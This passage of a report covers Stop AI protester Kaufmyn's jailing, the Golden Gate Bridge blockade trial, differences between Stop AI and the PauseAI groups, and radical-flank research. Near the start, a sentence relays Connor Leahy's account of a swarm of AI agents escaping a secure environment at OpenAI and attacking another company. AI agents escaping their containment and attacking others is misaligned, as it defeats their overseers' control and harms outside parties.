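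That list makes the interest look wider than it was. NDTV and International Business Times UK relied on the Guardian, and ynet and Al Bawaba reproduced the same post on X. Perhaps three newsrooms did most of the original reporting.

The summer's events, as well as the novelty, probably helped the case get press coverage. Researchers at the leading AI companies had signed their warning letter, and Senator Bernie Sanders had asked the companies to pause. Connor Leahy of the advocacy group ControlAI, a guest on the same Democracy Now! broadcast, described a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents had escaped a secure environment at OpenAI and attacked another company. A 69-year-old going to jail in August over a danger already in the news gave editors a bigger story than June's misdemeanor trial about a door.

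The coverage conveyed Kaufmyn's fear much better than her demand. Al Bawaba mentioned neither superintelligence nor a ban. International Business Times UK gave her call for a global ban one sentence, and NDTV wrote that she wanted ordinary people to put pressure on AI companies. ynet gave more detail, explaining what superintelligence means, what the group wants to stop and how she had defended herself in court.

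Kaufmyn had her best opportunity to make her case on Democracy Now!, which broadcast her at length. She said that AI systems might take control and kill everyone, then talked about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings. She said that "this needs to stop" and urged listeners to stop the executives responsible, but she didn't mention a ban or ask any government to act. Her jailing had given the program a reason to discuss the subject, but Leahy, a lobbyist who had broken no law, told the audience what to ask their representatives for. A few minutes after she spoke, he proposed making it a crime to create superintelligence, as it is to build a nuclear bomb.

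### The Golden Gate Bridge blockade

At about 8 a.m. on April 15, 2024, protesters drove onto the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped their cars across the southbound lanes. They wanted the United States to end its support for Israel's war in Gaza. Some linked their arms inside plastic pipes so police couldn't easily separate them. Traffic stopped in both directions for about four hours, according to *Jury Reportedly Deadlocked In Golden Gate Bridge Protester Trial* (Barmann, 2026).

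Police arrested 26 people. Jenkins's office charged all of them that August, eight with felonies, and filed 1,144 charges in total. A judge threw out most of the charges in November 2024. One felony case ended, and the 18 defendants not charged with felonies had their cases dismissed or went into diversion, which lets a defendant avoid a conviction by meeting conditions such as community service.

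Seven people went to trial on the remaining 57 charges, a total calculated from the list in American Community Media's *‘Moral Conviction is Not Criminal Intent’*. Each faced eight counts: one of felony conspiracy, one of trespass, four of false imprisonment, one of obstructing a thoroughfare and one of unlawful assembly. Sara Cantor, who had acted as the group's liaison with police, also faced one count of refusing to disperse.

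Their jury began deliberating on June 5, in the middle of Kaufmyn's trial. On July 2 it convicted all seven defendants of the misdemeanors other than trespass. The jury deadlocked on conspiracy, with ten jurors voting guilty, and on trespass, with eleven voting not guilty, so Judge Teresa Caffese declared a mistrial on both charges. Prosecutors dropped those charges at the sentencing on August 21. KALW's *Pro-Palestine protestors get jail time for 2024 Golden Gate Bridge demonstration* (2026) quotes a prosecutor saying that the defendants had been held accountable and that a retrial would use up courtroom resources.

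| | Kaufmyn | The seven bridge defendants |
|---|---|---|
| What they blocked | The front doors of a closed office, on a Saturday afternoon | A major commuter route, for about four hours on a Monday morning |
| Convictions | Trespass with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusal to disperse, after the judge dismissed a fourth | Four counts each of false imprisonment, one of obstructing a thoroughfare and one of unlawful assembly; for Cantor, also refusal to disperse |
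| Jail sentence | 14 days | 30 days, half of which they could serve in a work program |
| Expected time in jail | Seven days | One to two weeks |
| Money | Fines and fees, or 128 hours of community service | About $1,300 |
| Appeal | None reported | Planned, with the jail time on hold |

The bridge defendants received 30 days in jail and six months' probation. A work program, in which people sweep streets or pick up discarded needles, could replace 15 of the 30 days. Credit for the four days they spent in custody after their arrest would then leave eleven days in jail, which is consistent with the one to two weeks reported in KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge protesters receive their sentence*.

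### Intent and necessity

Kaufmyn argued that her crime was necessary. The bridge defendants also said they had acted to save lives, but their lawyers used this to argue that the defendants had no criminal intent. "Moral conviction is not criminal intent," Shaffy Moeel, one of the lawyers, said after the verdict.

The burden of proof favored the bridge defendants, because prosecutors had to prove intent, while Kaufmyn had to prove necessity herself. But someone who stops traffic to save lives in Gaza still intends to stop traffic, and the jury convicted on every charge that depended mainly on stopping it. Moeel overstated the result by saying the jurors had answered "no" when asked whether prosecutors had proved criminal intent. A hung jury is not an acquittal, and ten of the twelve jurors would have convicted on conspiracy.

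The trespass vote is the most useful comparison, because Kaufmyn's jury convicted her of a similar charge. She had gone to OpenAI to obstruct the company. The bridge protesters were trying to change American foreign policy, and the business they interfered with was presumably the bridge authority, which lost thousands of dollars in tolls. The jurors in the bridge case didn't explain their vote, but they probably saw the lost tolls as a side effect of the protest rather than its purpose.

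Some of the bridge testimony resembled a necessity defense. Sarah Ferrell told the jury that the executive branch, Congress and civil society had all failed, and that "there were no avenues left", according to Scripps News' *Felony charges dropped against Golden Gate Bridge protesters*. California judges had rejected that argument from antinuclear protesters in the 1980s, reasoning that lawful political action is always available. Another defendant, Bhavika Anandpura, said after the verdict that the group had never thought it would stop the genocide alone. That belief would have made it hard to argue that blocking the bridge was necessary to stop it. No report says that the seven asked for a jury instruction on necessity.

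### How much does disruption explain?

Drivers on the bridge faced hardships that nobody faced at OpenAI's closed office. Barmann reports that one woman testified to missing an important cancer appointment, and that Jenkins spoke of dehydrated drivers and children who had to "defecate in bags".

False imprisonment means unlawfully restraining someone's movement, so prosecutors need a person whom the defendant trapped, which explains the difference in charges fairly well. The day after the bridge protest, Jenkins publicly asked trapped drivers to come forward. The civil rights lawyer Rachel Lederman called the idea of false imprisonment "a bit far-fetched" in KQED's *Could protesters who shut down Golden Gate Bridge be charged*, but the jury accepted it. Each defendant faced five years in jail, with one year for each of the four false imprisonment counts and six months each for obstruction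 and unlawful assembly.

Disruption explains the sentences less well. If sentences rose in proportion to disruption, Kaufmyn's would have been a small fraction of those given to the bridge defendants, who held up thousands of people for hours. Their nominal terms were only about twice hers. The real gap may be smaller still, with roughly eleven days in jail and 15 days of work for each of them, compared with seven days in jail and 16 days of community service for her. These figures are rough because she could avoid the service by paying, and the jail could give the bridge defendants more credits.

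The bridge defendants' lawyers blamed politics for the severity of their case. Truthout's *Latest Case of “Palestine Exception” to Free Speech Is “Golden Gate Defendants”* quotes Tori Porell, a lawyer with Palestine Legal, who said San Francisco was far less harsh with people who blocked the same bridge over AIDS in 1989 and for Black Lives Matter in 2020. She also said that the police, not the protesters, closed the lanes in the other direction and failed to open a lane for emergency vehicles. KQED reported that 78 protesters from an earlier pro-Palestinian blockade of the Bay Bridge owed only a small amount of restitution, for one person's medical bill. That blockade also caused serious disruption, so disruption alone can't explain the felony charges over the Golden Gate Bridge.

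Kaufmyn's case is some evidence that Jenkins was strict with blockades in general. Her office prosecuted a nonviolent sit-in at an empty building before a jury, although the protest had nothing to do with Gaza. Jac Lyons, another of the bridge lawyers, told KALW that "any form of dissent is being punished now in San Francisco". This goes too far, since police had offered to let Kaufmyn's group protest on the sidewalk, but it explains both prosecutions better than hostility to one cause does. Jenkins may also have been strict with all blockades and stricter still with the one on the bridge.

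Critics on the other side thought the bridge sentences were too light. Mark Goldfeder, who directs the National Jewish Advocacy Center, said in JNS's *Legal expert slams ‘leniency’ of 30-day sentence for anti-Israel protesters* that prosecutors had asked for only 16 days, one for each of the four hours on each of four counts. But David (2026), in *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years*, reports that the sentence was far below what prosecutors had sought. David may have been counting the felony charge they began with. If Goldfeder is right, Caffese gave the seven almost twice what the prosecution wanted.

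Goldfeder also objected that groups planning another blockade could treat a penalty of this size as "an operating expense". Jenkins hoped jail would deter people from blockading bridges. Kaufmyn's shorter sentence did not deter her, and it brought Stop AI more coverage than her trial had.

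## How Stop AI differs from other groups that want AI development paused

The groups most similar to Stop AI are PauseAI, an international network of protest groups, and PauseAI US, a separate American organization with its own leadership. All three warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Stop AI differs from the other two mainly in that it wants a permanent halt and lets its members break the law to get it.

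### How the groups are connected

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Fortune, he took the name from an open letter the Future of Life Institute published that March, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on animal welfare, leads PauseAI US.

Kirchner and Reichstadter met through PauseAI. Morgan writes that they bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI didn't allow, and that Reichstadter first came to San Francisco in 2024 after meeting Kirchner. Elmore told Fortune, "I kicked them out," but PauseAI US's written statement is more compatible with the two men having left on their own.

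The groups split over whether to break the law. Both were willing to protest at OpenAI, and PauseAI US had demonstrated there with Kirchner in February 2024. They remained part of the same activist community after the split. The podcaster John Sherman interviewed both Kirchner and Elmore in 2024, and in March 2026 Stop AI joined a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race".

Stop AI also clashed with the wider AI safety movement. Transformer reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester jumped on stage at Effective Altruism Global, a conference many AI safety researchers attend, and called the speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, a "fucking murderer". Shah runs a global health charity and chairs the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. That April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has himself warned about extinction. The group also criticized Eliezer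 Yudkowsky on social media, though he campaigns against the race to AGI. One of its most prominent supporters was Émile Torres, who has called effective altruism "sort of a cult".

### Four differences

| | Stop AI | PauseAI | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A permanent worldwide ban | A temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems | A treaty pausing frontier AI until it is safe to proceed |
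| Breaking the law | Allowed, if nonviolent | Forbidden at protests | Forbidden |
| Main audience | AI companies, then City Hall from mid-2026 | AI companies and lawmakers | Members of Congress and the public |
| Talk about AI developers | Has called them murderers | Criticizes actions, not character | Publicly condemns named individuals |

PauseAI US wants governments to regulate the chips needed for the most powerful AI and to pause training runs above a threshold of computing power, according to Idealist's *PauseAI US*. People could keep using safe systems below the threshold. Holly Elmore says a pause should come before any other decision. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, an October 2026 interview, she said that a pause doesn't settle how society should ultimately handle AI, and that the public should get to deliberate first.

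If Stop AI is right that nobody can ever prove AGI safe, a pause that lasts until someone does would become a permanent ban. The groups would still disagree about existing models, which Stop AI's proposal would destroy. A pause is also easier for people who like technology to support. When Transformer described the protest groups as anti-AI, a commenter defending PauseAI quoted its claim that most of its people consider themselves "techno-optimists".

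PauseAI has a code of conduct for protesters, who promise to comply with local, regional and national laws and to follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety. Protesters following that code would probably not have started the February 2025 sit-in at OpenAI, and if they had, they would have moved to the sidewalk when officers gave them that option. Elmore also rejects lawbreaking, and told Fortune that her group's lobbying was "democratic change through democratic means".

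**The audience.** PauseAI does protest at companies. In June 2025 it demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments, and PauseAI called that its biggest protest yet. But it puts much more effort into politicians than Stop AI did in its first two years. The British chapter arranged a conference in the European Parliament and wrote an open letter that 63 UK politicians signed, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. (ControlAI goes further in this direction and holds no demonstrations at all.)

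PauseAI US brings volunteers to Washington to meet their representatives. One visit, in September 2026, took place about four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Elmore told Liron Shapira, who hosts the interviews and volunteers for the group, that congressional offices became far more receptive that month. Shapira described the same change. Staff who had told him "we're not doing the treaty" were asking within weeks how much money a government AI safety institute needed. Both have an interest in believing that lobbying works, but neither credited the lobbying alone. Coxon's warning from inside the industry seems to have made offices more receptive after years of meetings had failed to.

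**How they talk about AI developers.** PauseAI's code bans verbal aggression and derogatory remarks, and asks protesters to practice "action over doom", which is close to the change of tone that Hall wanted at Stop AI. At least one PauseAI protest strained the ban on derogatory remarks. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a forum user complained of a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI "sucks" and that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "reckless". The user found this juvenile and unlikely to build necessary bridges. Still, "reckless" is a criticism of the executives' conduct, and it's much milder than "murderer".

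Elmore is harsher. Asked in June 2026 about a philosopher who had joined Anthropic, she said in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "I called him a sellout." She has also argued for putting AI developers on trial and has invoked Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders. Although she is the most law-abiding of American protest leaders, she can sound as fierce as Stop AI. Stop AI differs in that its members put themselves before a court.

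PauseAI broke with her over this. In a letter reproduced in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it withdrew its endorsement of the American group's leaders and said that attacking people's character conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence. Many readers on LessWrong thought this went too far. Richard Ngo objected, according to another reader's summary, that such a rule leaves a group unable to acknowledge malicious people. Others pointed out that actions are the best evidence of character. PauseAI's practical argument is better than its argument from nonviolence. *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that many people in the industry feel trapped in a race they can't stop, and that PauseAI's own chief executive came from the industry. People like that might change sides, and insults make that harder.

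### What they said after the lockdown and the attack on Altman's house

PauseAI's leaders seem to have said little in public about the blockades while they were happening. The group's newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* mentioned the subpoena to Altman in a list of other news. In November 2025, while police were looking for Kirchner, PauseAI US publicly distanced itself from Stop AI.

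Stop AI doesn't appear to have answered PauseAI US directly. Its statement about Kirchner ended with "We will NEVER pause," which seems aimed at the groups asking for a pause, though it may just have been a slogan. Meanwhile, Hall was planning a more hopeful campaign to help organize a global general strike before AI took so many jobs that withholding labor would no longer matter, according to *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*.

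On April 10, 2026, someone attacked Altman's house with an incendiary weapon. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn the building. He had been on the public online forums of PauseAI and Stop AI, but both groups said he had never been a member.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server in about two years. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, but none of the 34 explicitly called for violence. After the attack, a moderator started deleting his posts, as the group usually does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them. Stop AI says he joined its forum, asked whether talking about violence would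 get him banned, and stopped posting after he was told a firm "yes".

The attack changed the emphasis of these statements more than their content, since both groups already prohibited violence. PauseAI now argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people who find no organization to join may act alone. Valerie Sizemore, one of five people then leading Stop AI, similarly told Fortune that nonviolent organizing would "give people something other than violence to do". The argument is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case doesn't fit it well, since he had found both groups and neither gave him enough to do or enough reason to stay.

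Stop AI made a bigger change by extending its promise of nonviolence to what its leaders say, which Elmore did not do. She complained to Fortune of being "smeared" by the association with the attacker, and pointed out that the forum belonged to the global group. Two months later she denounced people by name on Shapira's show. PauseAI objected to personal attacks after the April firebombing, but its protest code already banned derogatory remarks. Commenters on the letter also offered other explanations for its timing, including pressure from donors.

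### Does a radical group help the moderates?

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's most extreme members on its moderates the *radical flank effect*. A group that chains doors shut might make a group that writes to Congress look reasonable, or it might convince people that everyone worried about AI is a fanatic.

PauseAI US already relies on a version of the favorable argument. Its fundraising page, *PauseAI US*, says that most of its benefit will probably come from making more moderate safety measures possible, even if it never gets its treaty. Some readers of PauseAI's letter made the same case for keeping two organizations, one conciliatory and one confrontational, which would make Stop AI useful to PauseAI even if PauseAI strongly dislikes it.

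The best field evidence on how radical protests affect support for moderate groups comes from a British road blockade. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days by climbing onto the gantries above it. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys of 1,415 people from before and after the blockade. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group that was not involved, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group of people unexposed to the blockade, and a United Nations climate summit held at the same time could also have affected support.

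*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical one. Reading about a group with radical tactics made people support the moderates more, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands did not have this effect. If the result carries over to AI, Stop AI's chaining of OpenAI's doors might help PauseAI's reputation, but its demand for a permanent ban does little for it.

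The best evidence of damage comes from Barcelona, where riots broke out over the eviction of squatters in May 2016 while researchers were surveying residents. In *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'*, Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) compared people interviewed before and after the riots began. Support for 15-M, Spain's largely peaceful anti-austerity movement, was about 12 percentage points lower afterwards. The two groups should otherwise have been similar, because nobody had planned the survey around the riots.

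Riots are a poor comparison for a sit-in, but nonviolent disruption can also reduce public support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on protests that included highway blockades and vandalism. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause.

These findings are consistent if the effect depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. People who dislike a blockade may warm to a more moderate group if they see it as a rival, but turn against it if they think both belong to one movement. Friends of the Earth had a famous name of its own. PauseAI and Stop AI have such similar names that Fortune wrote an article to distinguish them, and PauseAI is even confused with PauseAI US. One person who commented on the disendorsement had hesitated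 to join PauseAI's British chapter because of Elmore's manner, wrongly assuming that PauseAI endorsed it. Another had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of things the American group had done. These are only two comments, but they show that some people confuse the groups even when they follow the subject closely.

Stop AI is probably too small to have had a measurable effect on the general public in either direction. Most people in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, but the gain for Friends of the Earth was under three points. If one American in a hundred has heard of Stop AI, a proportional gain would be about 0.03 points, which no ordinary poll could detect.

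Stop AI's effect on people who work on AI policy could be larger, because many of them know the group. Most of their visible reaction was negative. Readers on the forums disliked the blockades from the start, and the lockdown made some campaigners doubt the idea of a mass movement. But the damage can't have been decisive, since congressional offices were asking PauseAI US for advice ten months later. There is even less evidence that the blockades helped. When Elmore and Shapira explained why Congress had started listening, they talked about Coxon's resignation.

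### The hunger strike at Anthropic

On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter turned to a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street. According to Gazetteer SF, he demanded that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human existence, and call for an end to its development. Amodei never responded, and Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

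According to Morgan's timeline, he had left Stop AI the month before, so the hunger strike may not have been the group's protest, though news reports usually connected it with Stop AI. Transformer counts him as one of three people on hunger strike outside AI company offices that September.

Unlike a blockade, a hunger strike doesn't stop anyone from getting to work and needn't break any law, so PauseAI's rules would not obviously forbid it. It relies on the target's conscience, or on the embarrassment of letting a man starve at the door. That made Amodei a sensible choice, because he talks about the dangers of AI more than most executives do and had already more or less said most of what Reichstadter's second demand asked for. The third demand was hopeless, since the head of a company can't easily call for an end to its only business in response to one person's threat to die. If he did, anyone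 else with a cause could try the same thing.

A year later, in September 2026, Amodei publicly called for the industry to control the pace of AI development. Nothing connects this to the hunger strike, and he asked for much less than Reichstadter wanted.

### The students in Washington

The occupation of OpenAI's lobbying office on August 10, 2026, came closest to Stop AI's methods, although Stop AI had no known part in it. Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT brought more than 30 students into the lobby, where they unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future", Wilkins reports, and police arrested 13 of them. "My friends chose to risk arrest to bring the fight to OpenAI," said Raya Gupta, an organizer.

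The organizers said the protest was one of many across more than 20 states that month, all calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". They did not demand a ban. Signs in the lobby read "OpenAI bought my Senator", and the reported statements were about jobs, water and election spending, not extinction.

This gave the students some advantages over Stop AI. A lobbying office was a fitting place to protest against political influence, whereas locking the front door of a closed headquarters had no obvious connection to a worldwide treaty. An individual politician could also meet the students' demand immediately by keeping a distance from the companies. And people who have never thought about superintelligence still worry about jobs and water, which may be why the protest in a single lobby drew more people than Stop AI's gatherings that June. Sunrise also had a national organization to recruit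 from, so the message probably doesn't explain all of the difference in turnout.

A student pleading necessity would have an even harder time than Kaufmyn did, because campaign spending and job losses are political questions that voters and legislators routinely deal with.

### From OpenAI's doors to City Hall

In April 2026, Sizemore told Fortune that Stop AI was still focused on protesting at the headquarters of leading AI companies in San Francisco. By June 22, when Kaufmyn announced her sentence, Stop AI had begun turning to City Hall, and members planned to take their case to the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. This shift began before her stay-away order, so the order didn't cause it.

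Kaufmyn most hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the board's president. Gazetteer SF reports that they met when she was a professor and labor organizer at City College and he sat on the college's board, and that he once attended her divorce party. "I have such a warm place in my heart for him," she said.

San Francisco's supervisors can't give Stop AI what it wants. The city has no power over companies elsewhere, and state or federal law would limit what it could do to those within its borders. The board could hold a hearing or pass a resolution urging Congress to act, as it did in January 2024 when it called for a ceasefire in Gaza. Either would be a small result, but would give Stop AI its first endorsement from a government body, and asking is legal and takes few resources. Asking would also bring the group closer to what PauseAI has done all along.

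Stop AI's demand has led to no known hearing, resolution or reply from Mandelman. Protests at company offices continued. When police arrested people outside Anthropic's headquarters that November, Mission Local filed its story under Stop AI's name, which suggests that at least some members had returned to such protests.
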